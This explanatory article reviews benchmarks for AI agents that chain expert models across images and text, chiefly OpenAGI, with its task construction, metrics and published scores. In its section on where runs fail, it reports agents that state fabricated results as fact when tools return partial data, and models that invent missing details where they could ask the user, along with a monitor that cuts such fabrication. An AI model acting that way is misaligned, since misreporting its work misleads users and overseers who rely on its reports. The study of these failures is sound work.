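# Benchmarks for AI agents that combine expert models across images and text

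## How a language model combines expert models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, calls other software, reads the output and chooses the next step. Some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) test whether an agent can solve a task by combining expert models. An expert model does one job, such as colourising a photograph, finding the objects in it or translating a sentence. The language model has to pick the right expert models, put them in order and pass each one's output to the next. Researchers have published such benchmarks since 2023, but language models have improved so much that scores from before 2025 are a poor guide to current models.

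In one task from *OpenAGI* (Ge, Hua and colleagues, 2023), a language model receives a noisy, blurry, grey photograph and a question about it in English, and must answer in German. Suppose the photograph shows a man on a street and the question is what he is carrying. A denoising model first removes the speckle, a deblurring model sharpens the result, and a colourising model adds colour. A visual question answering model then takes the restored photograph and the English question and returns "umbrella", which a translation model turns into "Regenschirm".

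| Step | Expert model | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoising | Image | Image |
| 2 | Deblurring | Image | Image |
| 3 | Colourising | Image | Image |
| 4 | Visual question answering | Image and text | Text |
| 5 | Translation | Text | Text |

The planner is the language model that reads the request and decides on these steps. Its plan is its choice of tools, with their order and inputs, and the reference plan is the one a benchmark counts as correct. A tool is anything the agent can call, including an expert model, a search service or a file editor. A tool's modality is the kind of data it takes in or gives out (image, text, audio or video).

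Steps 1 to 3 form a chain, in which each step feeds only the next. The whole plan is non-linear because the photograph and the question arrive by separate branches that meet at step 4. In a harder version of the task, the question is missing a word, which a sixth model has to fill in. Both branches then require processing before they meet, and they can run at the same time.

### Which tool can follow which

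One tool can follow another only if it accepts the type of output the first one produces. A translation model, for example, cannot work on a photograph. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built on this rule. It connects two tools only where the output type of one matches the input type of the other, so an image classifier, which returns a text label, can feed a Wikipedia search. Ge and colleagues also applied the rule in their training experiments. Once the planner had named one model, software limited its next choice to models that accept that model's output.

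Type matching removes plans that cannot run, but it leaves many that run and give wrong or worse results. The three restoration models all turn an image into an image, so the rule allows them in any of six orders. It also allows a planner to skip all three and ask the question about the grey, blurred image. English and German are both text, so the rule also allows a planner to translate the question too early, or to replace the translator with a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive or negative.

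Some of the other plans that pass are good. Ma and colleagues looked for tools that could replace an image classifier ahead of a text generator, and accepted three after checking them by hand. They chose captioning and visual question answering because their types match, and object detection because it does much the same job as image classification. Strict comparison with a single reference plan would count all three substitutions as errors.

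### Why the design appeared in 2023

In early 2023 the widely used language models handled only text, and separate models analyzed and generated images. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, argued that training one conversational model on both text and images would take a great deal of data and computing power, and that each new modality, such as video or voice, might require retraining. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, added that many requests need several models working in sequence, and that language models were still weaker than specialist models at some tasks.

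Both groups relied on the observation that a model's function can be described in text, so a planner that reads only text can still choose among models that handle pictures or sound. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, call this arrangement "delegated perception". Expert models turn the picture or recording into captions, box coordinates or transcripts, and the language model reasons about those. This conversion loses information. If a captioning model describes a photograph as "a man on a street", a text-only planner has no information about an umbrella in the photograph unless it requests more detail.

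That loss pushed developers towards models that take in images directly. They first attached image encoders to existing language models, and later built models that process text and images together from the start. Mokaria and colleagues give GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, as examples of the later models. Such a model could attempt the German question without any expert models. *Beyond Pipelines*, a 2025 survey, describes a similar shift in planning, from hand-built workflows that use a language model as one component to models trained to plan and call tools.

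Agents still combine tools, even though the original purpose of doing so has gone. Those in the 2026 survey often look at the image themselves and then direct a set of specialised tools. But the case for testing this skill on tasks that the planner can now do alone is weaker.

### HuggingGPT and Visual ChatGPT

Shen and colleagues built HuggingGPT around ChatGPT and Hugging Face, a public website where developers share trained models. HuggingGPT used more than 400 models covering 24 types of task, and it handles a request in four stages.

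The first is task planning. ChatGPT turns the request into a list in which every entry has four fields: the type of task, an ID number, the IDs of any entries that must finish first, and the inputs. The prompt includes a few worked examples of good lists. When an entry needs the output of an earlier step, that output does not exist yet, so ChatGPT writes a placeholder that names the step. For the German answer, the question-answering entry would have the English question as its text input and a placeholder for the colouriser's picture as its image input. It would also list the colouriser as a step that must finish first.

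The next step is to choose a model, since Hugging Face offers many for the same job. Software selects models of the right task type, ranks them by downloads and puts the descriptions of the top ten into the prompt. ChatGPT then picks one. Shen and colleagues treat downloads as a rough sign of quality, and they needed a filter like this because the prompt had no room for every description.

In the execution stage, the system runs the chosen models and replaces each placeholder with the real file. Entries that do not depend on each other run in parallel. Finally, in response generation, ChatGPT receives a log of the whole process and writes the reply.

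HuggingGPT fixes its entire plan before anything runs. This saves calls to the language model, but Shen and colleagues concede that it cannot guarantee that every step is correct. Visual ChatGPT works one step at a time and has 22 vision tools. In the paper's main example, a user uploads a picture of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower based on the same depth, then for a cartoon version. One model estimates the depth, another draws a red flower to fit it, and a third changes the style. After each output, ChatGPT decides whether it needs another tool. It never receives the images themselves. It works from file names, which record the operation that produced each picture and the picture it started from.

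Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the tool descriptions to see what would fail. Without a tool's name, ChatGPT tried different names until it produced a real one or caused an error. Without a note on when to use the tool, it treated a change of style as a request to replace an object. Without the input format, it supplied the wrong inputs. These are single illustrated cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

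Ge and colleagues wrote that many papers in the field gave only qualitative results, and they named HuggingGPT as an example. The criticism fits HuggingGPT's early demonstrations, but Shen and colleagues later added quantitative evaluations. They used GPT-4 to write reference plans for 3,497 requests, and people wrote plans for another 46 complex ones. They also used GPT-4 to judge plans, but warned that its verdicts were not always right.

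Ma and colleagues objected instead that HuggingGPT scored only the accuracy of plans and never ran them. This is also not quite fair to the later version, in which three people followed 130 requests through to the final reply. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, about 91% of plans could run but only about 63% of requests ended in a satisfactory result, so plans that could run evidently often failed to produce a useful answer.

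### Where a run can fail

A language model may misunderstand the request before it starts planning. When Ge and colleagues gave the German-answer task to three planners, GPT-3.5 produced a sensible non-linear plan, while the much smaller Flan-T5-Large struggled to understand the question. Current models rarely fail so plainly, but they still misread instructions. In *Beyond APIs* (2026), a test in which models that take in images plan jobs with physical tools, half of the ordering errors came from a misread instruction, so an apparent weakness in ordering may actually be a failure to understand the request.

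A planner that has understood the request can still choose the wrong tools. Vicuna-7B, the third planner in the 2023 comparison, included every available model in its plan. In *Beyond APIs*, the most common failure for all seven models analysed was replacing at least one necessary tool with an irrelevant one. Visibility explained little of this, since only 22% of the missed tools were hidden or too small to recognise. In 41% of cases, the model had correctly identified the tool in an earlier exercise but left it out of the plan. These figures are for physical tools such as hammers and may not apply to expert models such as denoisers, but the distinction between identifying a tool and judging when it is needed surely does.

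A model that chooses among tools also needs to recognize when it should use none. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) mixes tasks that require a tool with tasks that a model should answer directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are nearly the same size, but they differed by 89 percentage points on the direct tasks. The Llama models tended to call a tool every time.

Running the right tools in the wrong order can also spoil the result. Ge and colleagues ran the same four restoration models on a damaged photograph in two different orders. In both orders, each model's output was a valid type of input for the next, but one order left visibly more noise and stranger colours.

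A planner can also give a tool the wrong input. It might choose all five tools correctly and put them in the right order, but give the question-answering model the original photograph instead of the restored one. Because both are images, the run would continue. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) sorts input mistakes into five categories, including input names that the tool does not recognise, values that stray from the task and values that break the format in the tool's documentation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an experiment with ambiguous requests in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing details when they should have asked the user.

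Even with a flawless plan, the result depends on the expert models. A colouriser adds plausible colours because the picture no longer contains the true ones. If the user asks what colour the umbrella is, the answer will be a guess, even if the plan and the German are correct. Expert models also perform badly on pictures unlike those in their training data. Ge and colleagues found that a sequence of models that had worked before restored only a few colours properly and left noise and blur in images from a different source.

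This makes the last stage, checking the result, more important. In 2023, Wu and colleagues recognised that their system needed a step to compare its results with what the user wanted, but they left it for future work. The problem is still open. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs by four agents, which worked with files, databases and a web server. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%.

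The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Models usually reported the failure when a tool refused outright, but they fabricated results in up to 38% of runs when it returned partial data. A badly restored photograph seems closer to partial data than to a refusal, because the tool returns something that looks usable. A separate monitor that checked claims against the tools' actual outputs raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, though many failures remained.

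Each kind of benchmark measures different parts of this process. A mistake at any stage can lower the score on the finished picture or sentence, so the score does not show which stage failed. Comparing the written plan with a reference plan tests only the choice and order of tools, and sometimes their inputs, so a poor result from the colouriser does not affect the score. Running the plan reveals inputs that a tool rejects. To test whether an agent checks its own work, a benchmark needs tools that sometimes fail or a way to inspect the agent's final output.

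## Building tasks from input and output types

Ge and colleagues also used type matching to produce tasks in bulk. They started with publicly available expert models rather than user requests, found public datasets to suit the models, and then corrupted the data so that a single model would usually no longer be enough. For example, if noise is added to a labelled photograph, the planner has to call a denoiser before the classifier, but the original label is still the right answer.

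### The expert models and their data

OpenAGI has 14 kinds of expert model. The last column of the table shows how many of the benchmark's 185 tasks need each kind, based on Ge and colleagues' full task list.

| Expert model | Takes in | Gives out | Tasks that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution (adds fine detail) | Image | Image | 88 |
| Denoising | Image | Image | 88 |
| Deblurring | Image | Image | 88 |
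| Colourising | Image | Image | 88 |
| Image classification | Image | Text | 30 |
| Object detection | Image | Text | 30 |
| Captioning | Image | Text | 30 |
| Text-to-image generation | Text | Image | 2 |
| Translation | Text | Text | 85 |
| Filling in a masked word | Text | Text | 42 |
| Summarising | Text | Text | 4 |
| Sentiment analysis | Text | Text | 4 |
| Visual question answering | Image and text | Text | 60 |
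| Question answering | Text and text | Text | 8 |

Each row corresponds to a specific model. T5 translates, Stable Diffusion generates images, and Restormer, an image restoration network, does the denoising and deblurring. OpenAGI's planner only has to name the task, whereas HuggingGPT's had to choose among many models for the same task. Ge and colleagues left that choice for future work.

The images and text come from six standard datasets. ImageNet-1K has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and COCO has more than 200,000 images of everyday scenes, with labels for 80 kinds of object. TextVQA pairs photographs with questions that require reading text in the photograph, such as the number on a player's jersey. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with summaries, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank labels the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and SQuAD has questions about passages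 from Wikipedia.

Ge and colleagues picked datasets that matched or resembled the experts' own training data. For example, as their names show, the question-answering expert is a DistilBERT model trained on SQuAD, and the summariser is a BART model trained on CNN articles. This seems sensible in a test of planning, because an expert that fails on unfamiliar data would worsen the result of a good plan. It also means the experts work under favourable conditions. One pairing looks like a mistake, because the sentiment expert, FinBERT, is a model for financial text but has to judge sentences from film reviews.

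### Damaging the data

Four of the six alterations act on images. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, Gaussian noise adds random speckle, greyscale conversion removes the colour, and lowering the resolution removes fine detail. A fifth, word masking, replaces one random word in a sentence with a marker. The table includes an expert designed to undo each of these five.

Translation, the sixth alteration, changes the answer instead of the input. Every text input in the printed list is in English, but about half of the tasks that end in text require German output. For those tasks, the planner has to add a translator at the end, even though the input needs no repair.

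Because the data started out intact, nobody has to write the answers. The undamaged photograph is the reference for a restoration task, and the original label, caption or answer is the reference for other tasks. This is the method's main attraction, since answers are often the most expensive part of a benchmark.

However, the automatic answers are imperfect because no model can reverse some of the damage with certainty. In one sample, Ge and colleagues took the sentence "A big burly grizzly bear is shown with grass in the background" and masked the word "with". A model that filled the gap with "eating" would produce a good sentence that differs from the original. Similarly, a model can't be certain of the original colours of an image that was converted to greyscale.

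The German references are another weak point, because Ge and colleagues made them with a translation model. The German answer for the bear sentence puts the bear in the background, while the English puts only the grass there. In another sample, the answer to a question about the theme of the 50th Super Bowl is "Goldener Jahrestag", a literal translation of "golden anniversary", though a German speaker would more likely say "goldenes Jubiläum". If the agent uses the same translation model as a tool, the model's mistakes won't lower the agent's score, and a better translation could score lower.

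### From six categories to 185 tasks

Ge and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories by input and output type. They gave the total without showing the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct because the printed list has a regular structure. Each of the four defects may be present or absent in a photograph, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The benchmark leaves out the undamaged photograph, so 15 remain.

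| Category | How the number arises | Tasks | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to image | 15 combinations of defects | 15 | Restore a blurry, grey photograph |
| Image to text | 15 combinations × 3 kinds of output × 2 languages | 90 | Name the objects in a noisy photograph, in German |
| Text to image | Text with or without a masked word | 2 | Draw a picture from a sentence with a masked word |
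| Text to text | 5 kinds of output × with or without a masked word | 10 | Summarise an English text in German |
| Image and text to text | 15 combinations × question with or without a masked word × 2 languages | 60 | Answer a question about a low-resolution photograph, in English |
| Text and text to text | Document with or without a masked word × the same for the question × 2 languages | 8 | Answer a question about a document in German, with a word masked in each |

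The three kinds of output from an image are a caption, a class label and a list of object names. The five kinds from a text are a summary in English or German, a sentiment label in English or German, and a German translation.

The first four categories contain 117 tasks, which Ge and colleagues call linear because their plans are chains. The last two contain the 68 non-linear tasks, in which a question-answering model combines two inputs. Only 32 of these tasks require other tools to process both inputs first. Thirty of them pair a damaged photograph with a masked question, and the other two have a masked word in both the document and the question. In the remaining 36 non-linear tasks, at least one input goes straight to the question-answering model, so the plan is hardly more complicated than a chain. None of the 68 tasks has a tool whose output feeds two others.

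Ge and colleagues explain the categories with examples that suggest more variety than their list of 185 tasks contains. One example is to detect the objects in an image and describe them in a sentence, which would take an object detector and a text generator. Another is to translate two film reviews into German and summarise them. Neither task is on the list, and the table of experts has no text generator.

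The list is also very uneven. Of the 185 tasks, 165 (89%) start from a damaged image, while only two produce an image from text. Damaged images dominate because the benchmark pairs each of 15 combinations of defects with the same 11 endings: one restored image, six kinds of text about the image and four versions of a question about it.

Image restoration also accounts for most of the individual steps: 352 of the 649 (54%) in a full set of correct plans for all 185 tasks. An average over the whole benchmark therefore depends heavily on whether the planner calls the right restorers. A planner that could not use the summariser, the sentiment classifier, the text-to-image generator or the document question-answering model would fail on only 18 tasks.

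Adding more image defects would make this worse. A fifth defect, such as scratches, would produce 31 combinations and 361 tasks, 341 of which would start with a damaged image. The number of tasks would almost double, although a planner would have only one more expert to learn about.

### One task from start to finish

One of the longer chains starts with a low-resolution, noisy, blurry, grey image and ends with a class label in German. To build this task from an ImageNet photograph labelled "umbrella", for example, software lowers the resolution, adds noise and blur, removes the colour, and translates the label into "Regenschirm".

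The planner never receives the photograph. It receives a sentence that names all four defects and ends "how to return the class label in German step by step?", along with the names of the experts. A correct plan has six steps:

1. Super-resolution turns the small image into a larger, more detailed one.
2. Denoising removes the speckle.
3. Deblurring sharpens the edges.
4. Colourising adds plausible colours.
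5. Image classification returns the text "umbrella".
6. Translation returns "Regenschirm".

The first four steps follow the better of the two orders that Ge and colleagues compared on a damaged photograph. Software then runs the plan and compares the output with the stored label.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Formal-LLM*, wrote the type rules behind such plans as a grammar, in which an image (I) or a text (T) can come only from certain tools:

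I → A I | C T

T → B I | D T | E I T | F T T

The vertical bar means "or". A stands for any tool that turns an image into an image, B for one that turns an image into a text, C for one that turns a text into an image, and D for one that turns a text into a text. E takes an image and a text and returns a text, and F takes two texts and returns a text. The first line means that an image can come from an A tool applied to an image or from a C tool applied to a text.

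The planner in this system works backwards from the required output type. For the German class label, it starts with T (text), replaces that with D T (a translator applied to text), then with D B I (a translator applied to the output of an image classifier), and then expands the image I four times to reach D B A A A A I. Read from right to left, this is the damaged image, four restorers, the classifier and the translator. At each step, software limits the planner to replacements the grammar allows, so every model in the finished plan receives the type of input it accepts.

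Like OpenAGI's own type rule, the grammar allows poor plans, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the last two steps are fixed and no restorer appears twice, it allows 65 plans for this task.

A plan can be poor even when its types match. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task is to name the objects in a blurry, grey image. The plan classifies the original image, separately colourises it, and gives both results to the visual question answering model. Li and colleagues count this plan as valid because the types match at every step. But it never deblurs the image or runs the object detector, and the question-answering model receives a class label instead of a question.

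Li and colleagues' grammar has 15 tools, one more than OpenAGI's tables list. The extra tool converts text to text and is probably the text generator that Ge and colleagues mention in passing. Li and colleagues also allow each tool only once per task, to prevent endless plans such as repeatedly summarizing a summary. But the two OpenAGI tasks with a masked word in both the document and the question need the same word-filling model twice, which this rule doesn't allow.

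### How OpenAGI measures difficulty

Ge and colleagues define each task's difficulty level as the number of models in a solution written by a person. The German class label task is at level 6. Only one task is at level 7, the highest. Its inputs are a photograph with all four defects and a question with a masked word, and the answer must be in German.

If the levels follow the number of models that each task needs, they should be distributed like this:

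| Models needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 | 31 | 53 | 52 | 30 | 9 | 1 |

More than half of the tasks need three or four models. Nine need only one, even though Ge and colleagues describe all 185 as multi-step. These nine include removing noise from a photograph and translating an intact English text into German. They also include answering an English question about an intact English document, which counts as non-linear because it takes two inputs.

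The printed levels differ from this count by one in nine places, with four too low and five too high. For example, a German caption and a German class label for the worst kind of photograph both need six models (four restorers, one model that reads the image and a translator), but the caption is at level 5 and the label is at level 6. The other eight discrepancies are in the questions about images. With a masked question and an answer in English, a noisy, grey photograph is at level 5, but one that also has low resolution is at level 4, even though an additional defect cannot make the task shorter.

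These may be typing errors, or the people who wrote the solutions may have left out or added a model. Mistakes in the solutions would matter more, because Ge and colleagues also used some hand-written plans as examples in the planners' prompts. Either way, the discrepancies affect only 5% of the tasks and would mainly matter to someone who groups results by level.

A more serious objection is that the number of models is a crude measure of a task's difficulty. Restoring a photograph with all four defects is at level 4, and the planner has to choose among 24 orders, some of which give visibly worse results. Answering in German when both the document and the question have a masked word is also at level 4, but the order is almost forced. The two gaps can be filled in either order, but the answer has to come next and the translation last. The level also doesn't reflect how hard it is to work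 out which models the task needs.

### One plan for a hundred samples

Each task comes with 100 data samples, for a total of 18,500. For the German class label task, the samples are 100 damaged photographs, each paired with its class label in German. The planner writes one plan from the task description, and the expert models run it on all 100 samples.

The samples therefore make the measurement of each plan more reliable, since one unusually easy or difficult photograph has little influence on the average. But the number of planning problems remains 185, and many of them are similar. For example, captioning a noisy photograph in English differs from captioning a blurry one by only one word in the description and one model in the plan.

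This arrangement also rules out plans that adapt to each photograph. If one photograph in the set has heavy noise and another has hardly any, both go through the same denoiser. An agent that looked at each photograph and skipped needless steps might do better, but a benchmark with one plan per description doesn't allow this.

### Tasks without a right answer

The published version of OpenAGI also has open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer. These tasks also use tools from LangChain, a software library for connecting language models to other programs. The tools include Google Search, Wikipedia and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers mathematical and factual questions.

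The main example is a request for an artwork on the theme "Gao Shan Liu Shui", Chinese for "High Mountain and Flowing Water". With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the system wrote a branching plan and produced a painting, a poem and a piece of music. A second example, a travel report, used the much smaller Vicuna-7B as the planner.

These are much closer to something a person might want, and the first has features that the 185 benchmark tasks lack, since it turns a single theme into three separate products, one of which is sound. Ge and colleagues have no automatic way to score such work. They mention human evaluation as an alternative to reference answers, but they present the artwork and the travel report as illustrations, without scoring them. Their reported scores for planners come from the benchmark tasks and compare finished outputs with references.

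### What the method makes easy and what it leaves out

Building tasks from types gives systematic coverage with very little effort. The list includes every combination of the chosen defects and endings, so a researcher can compare two tasks that differ in only one respect, such as the presence of noise or the language of the answer. Hand-written tasks rarely allow such clean comparisons. Anyone with a new expert model and a matching dataset can also extend the benchmark without writing answers. Later benchmarks also started from the tools, and some sampled their tasks from a tool graph, a diagram that shows which tools can use another tool's output as input.

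The method can only produce tasks for the types and alterations its designers chose. OpenAGI's benchmark tasks have no audio or video, which Ge and colleagues left for future work. The benchmark also has no tasks that go from text to image and back to text, although its expert models could draw a picture from a sentence and then caption it.

The image tasks also omit undamaged photographs. Captioning a clean photograph is probably a much more common request than captioning a blurry, grey one, and it would test whether a planner can avoid calling restorers when none are needed. Without such tasks, a planner that always calls at least one restorer on an image is never wrong to do so. The text tasks do include intact inputs, so a planner that always tries to fill in a masked word would make mistakes on them.

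Few people would make most of these requests. Someone with a damaged family photograph may well want it restored, and might ask what a sign in it says. It is harder to imagine anyone wanting a German class label for a photograph with four separate defects. Most people also wouldn't begin by listing the defects, and a task description that lists them may reveal much of the plan.

OpenAGI is now mainly of historical interest. Its code page presents a package for building agents for AIOS, an operating system for AI agents, and refers readers elsewhere for the 2023 experiments. But researchers still build tests by damaging good images. *Self-Evolving Agentic Image Restoration via Deliberate Planning and Intuitive Execution* (2026) describes an agent that repairs photographs with a set of restoration models. Its synthetic test set has 1,440 images with 16 combinations of defects.

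The information given to the planner has changed more than the images have. In that system, a separate model trained to judge image quality identifies the defects, and GPT-4o plans the repair. *OPERA* (2026), which reports results on the same groups of test images, gives the planner the photograph itself and the request "How to restore this image?" The planner has to recognize that the photograph is noisy or blurred before it can choose a tool, whereas OpenAGI's task descriptions stated the defects.

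## Scoring the finished output

OpenAGI tests a planner by running its plan and comparing the result with a stored answer or, for a few tasks, with the text of the request. It scores only the final image or text, so a planner gets no credit for choosing sensible tools if the result is poor, and no penalty for an odd plan that works. Ge and colleagues published scores for three commercial models of 2023, GPT-4, Claude-2 and GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the scoring method now matters more than the scores. Researchers still use two of its three metrics to judge generated text and images.

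### From a plan to a score

The planner reads a one-sentence task description and writes its plan, often as numbered steps in ordinary English. GPT-3.5 then parses the plan into a list of tool names. Software runs the tools on the task's 100 samples and scores each output with one of three metrics, depending on the type of task.

| Metric | What it compares | Tasks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Score | A generated image with a text | 2 |
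| BERT Score | A text output with the reference text | 168 |
| ViT Score | A restored image with the undamaged original | 15 |

All three metrics work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture or a piece of text, and similar items tend to get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

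The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so the similarity depends only on their directions. Suppose a network gave the original photograph the embedding (3, 4) and the restored one (4, 3). The numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. An unrelated picture with the embedding (4, −3) would get 0. Real embeddings often have several hundred numbers.

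ViT Score applies this formula directly to two images. It computes both embeddings with a Vision Transformer, a network that divides a picture into small squares and analyses them together. The network may well recognise an umbrella through some blur, so a badly restored photograph can still earn a fairly high score. A ViT Score of 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret without the damaged photograph's score before any repair, which the published results don't include.

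CLIP Score can compare a picture with a text because CLIP is a pair of networks, one for each. Its training data were 400 million images from the web with their captions, and training raised the similarity of true pairs while lowering that of mismatched ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text, image), 0)

They chose the factor of 2.5 because the cosines they observed generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. The software library that OpenAGI cites multiplies the cosine by 100 instead, according to its documentation, Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*. A picture and a text with a cosine of 0.3 therefore score 0.75 by the original formula and 30 in the library, but neither score means that the picture is 75% or 30% right.

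BERT Score compares two texts token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe it, a language model first gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it. Software then pairs each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference and averages those similarities to get precision. Doing the same from the reference's side gives recall, and the two combine into one number:

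F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the output is "red umbrella" and the reference is "a red umbrella", then "red" and "umbrella" might each match their counterparts at 0.95, while "a" has no close match and scores 0.65. Precision would be 0.95, recall would be (0.65 + 0.95 + 0.95)/3 = 0.85, and F1 would be about 0.90.

Unlike counting shared words, this method can give paraphrases high scores. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Older word-matching metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though only the second keeps the meaning.

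Raw BERT scores tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling each score to (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. With a baseline of 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems. Ge and colleagues report that they normalised both BERT and CLIP scores, so the size of their scores depends partly on that choice.

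### The results for untrained planners

Ge and colleagues tested each planner with no examples and then with a few hand-written plans in the prompt. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the three metrics. For GPT-4 with examples, it is (0.3055 + 0.6307 + 0.6480)/3 = 0.5281. The last column below leaves out CLIP Score and averages the other two.

| Planner | Examples | CLIP | BERT | ViT | Overall | Without CLIP |
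|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 0 | 0.2076 | 0.5058 | 0.2378 | 0.357 |
| Claude-2 | None | 0 | 0.2111 | 0.4082 | 0.2064 | 0.310 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 0 | 0.1914 | 0.2437 | 0.1450 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4 | A few | 0.3055 | 0.6307 | 0.6480 | 0.5281 | 0.639 |
| Claude-2 | A few | 0.2543 | 0.5038 | 0.5416 | 0.4332 | 0.523 |
| GPT-3.5 | A few | 0 | 0.3820 | 0.7497 | 0.3772 | 0.566 |

Examples more than doubled every planner's overall score, which is the clearest result in the table. GPT-4 had the highest overall score both with and without examples. The finer comparisons are much less certain.

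The main problem is that text-to-image generation makes up only two of the 185 tasks (about 1%) but a third of the overall score. Without those two tasks, GPT-3.5 overtakes Claude-2 when both are given examples, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shrinks from 0.151 to 0.074.

GPT-3.5 probably scored zero on text-to-image because its plan produced no image. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and even a poor match usually scores a little above zero, so an average of exactly 0 over 100 samples is hard to explain otherwise. If GPT-3.5 had matched GPT-4's 0.3055 on text-to-image, its overall score would have been 0.479, ahead of Claude-2, so the order of these two planners may depend on a single plan.

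Dropping the metric may not be the right correction, because doing so gives half the weight to image restoration, which makes up only 8% of the benchmark. Weighting each metric by its number of tasks gives 0.629 for GPT-4, 0.504 for Claude-2 and 0.408 for GPT-3.5. This restores the published order, with Claude-2 well ahead of GPT-3.5, but it also makes the total almost entirely a BERT Score. With the same weighting, GPT-4 and Claude-2 are nearly level without examples (0.230 and 0.225), since Claude-2 was slightly better on text.

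The three metrics also have different ceilings. GPT-4's CLIP Score of 0.3055 seems to be a typical cosine similarity for an image that matches its text. If CLIP Scores rarely pass 0.4 on this scale, even a planner with perfect text and perfectly restored images would get an overall score of only about 0.8. Multiplying the CLIP Scores by the original factor of 2.5 would raise GPT-4's overall score from 0.528 to 0.681 without any change in its plans. A score of 0.528 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 succeeded on 53% of tasks.

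### Why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at restoring images

With examples, GPT-3.5 had a ViT Score of 0.7497 and GPT-4 had 0.6480. Because the test was small, these scores are only weak evidence that GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was better at planning image repairs.

The test set held 18 or 19 tasks, about 10% of the total. If it followed the proportions of the full benchmark, about 17 had text outputs and only one or two required a restored image. Each task has a single plan for all 100 of its images, so the gap of 0.10 could come from GPT-4 leaving out one restorer or putting the same restorers in a worse order.

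The two planners may still differ in ability. Showing this would require running both on all 15 restoration tasks, ideally several times, since a language model can write different plans for the same request. GPT-4's lead on BERT Score (0.6307 against 0.3820) comes from more tasks and is more convincing, though 17 tasks are still few.

The 2024 papers that reused the benchmark kept its three metrics. Li and colleagues also reported a separate score for tasks that need a branching plan, which is useful because an average over all tasks can hide a weakness there. *AIOS Compiler* (2024) left out ReAct, a method in which the planner reads the result of each step before choosing the next one. ReAct needs those results as text, but some of OpenAGI's intermediate results are images.

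### What the planner knew about its tools

In the main test without examples, the planner received the task description but no list of tools. It had to guess what kinds of tools were available, and its score depended partly on whether its wording resembled the tools' names.

One plan that Ge and colleagues print shows the problem. The task was to restore a low-resolution, blurry, grey image. The plan begins with collecting more data or images, for which OpenAGI has no tool, and then lists deblurring, denoising, raising the resolution, improving the contrast and sharpening. The first three of these clearly match tools, although the task description doesn't mention noise. Sharpening would probably mean calling the deblurring model again. No step adds colour, so the restored image would stay grey, whereas a planner with information about the colouriser might well have called it.

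Ge and colleagues then ran the test with two fuller prompts. When the prompt listed the names of the tools, GPT-4's overall score rose from 0.2378 to 0.3299. When it also described what each tool was for, the score reached 0.3717. These gains suggest that part of the low initial score came from missing information. But the prompt with names also included instructions for the planner to use only the listed models and to keep its list as short as possible, so the names may not account for all of the first gain.

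Even with descriptions, GPT-4 scored 0.156 lower than it did with a few worked examples. Besides tool names, the examples show the expected format and which restorers to use for which defects. Ge and colleagues observed that many plans written after examples could run without a parser to translate them.

The printed prompt with descriptions covers 13 of the 14 tools. It leaves out image deblurring, even though the task in the same prompt is about a noisy, blurry, grey image and 88 tasks across the benchmark need deblurring. If the planners received the prompt in this form, 0.3717 probably understates the value of tool descriptions. But the omission could also be an error only in the printed version.

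### The parser between the plan and the tools

As the parser, GPT-3.5 can raise a planner's score by reading a vague plan generously, or lower it by misreading a good one. Its prompt lists the tool names, and it has to extract a sequence of them from the planner's text, dropping any name that isn't on the list. For example, it has to match "an upsampling method" to the super-resolution model.

The parser's printed list has 13 names and omits Fill Mask, the tool that supplies a missing word. OpenAGI has 42 tasks with a masked word, 23% of the total. These are 41 of the 168 tasks with text outputs and one of the two text-to-image tasks. If the experiments used the same list, the parser would have deleted the Fill Mask step even when a planner correctly included it, so no planner whose text went through the parser could have carried out a complete plan for any of these tasks.

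The effect on the scores is hard to estimate. In one of the benchmark's samples, the question asks what number is on a player's jersey, with the word "on" masked. A question-answering model could easily return the correct answer, 22, without that word. A summary of a long article would also suffer little from one missing word. Other gaps matter more. If "number" were masked, the answer could be the colour of the jersey or the name on it. All the planners that used the parser would have had the same problem, so it may have lowered their scores without changing their order much.

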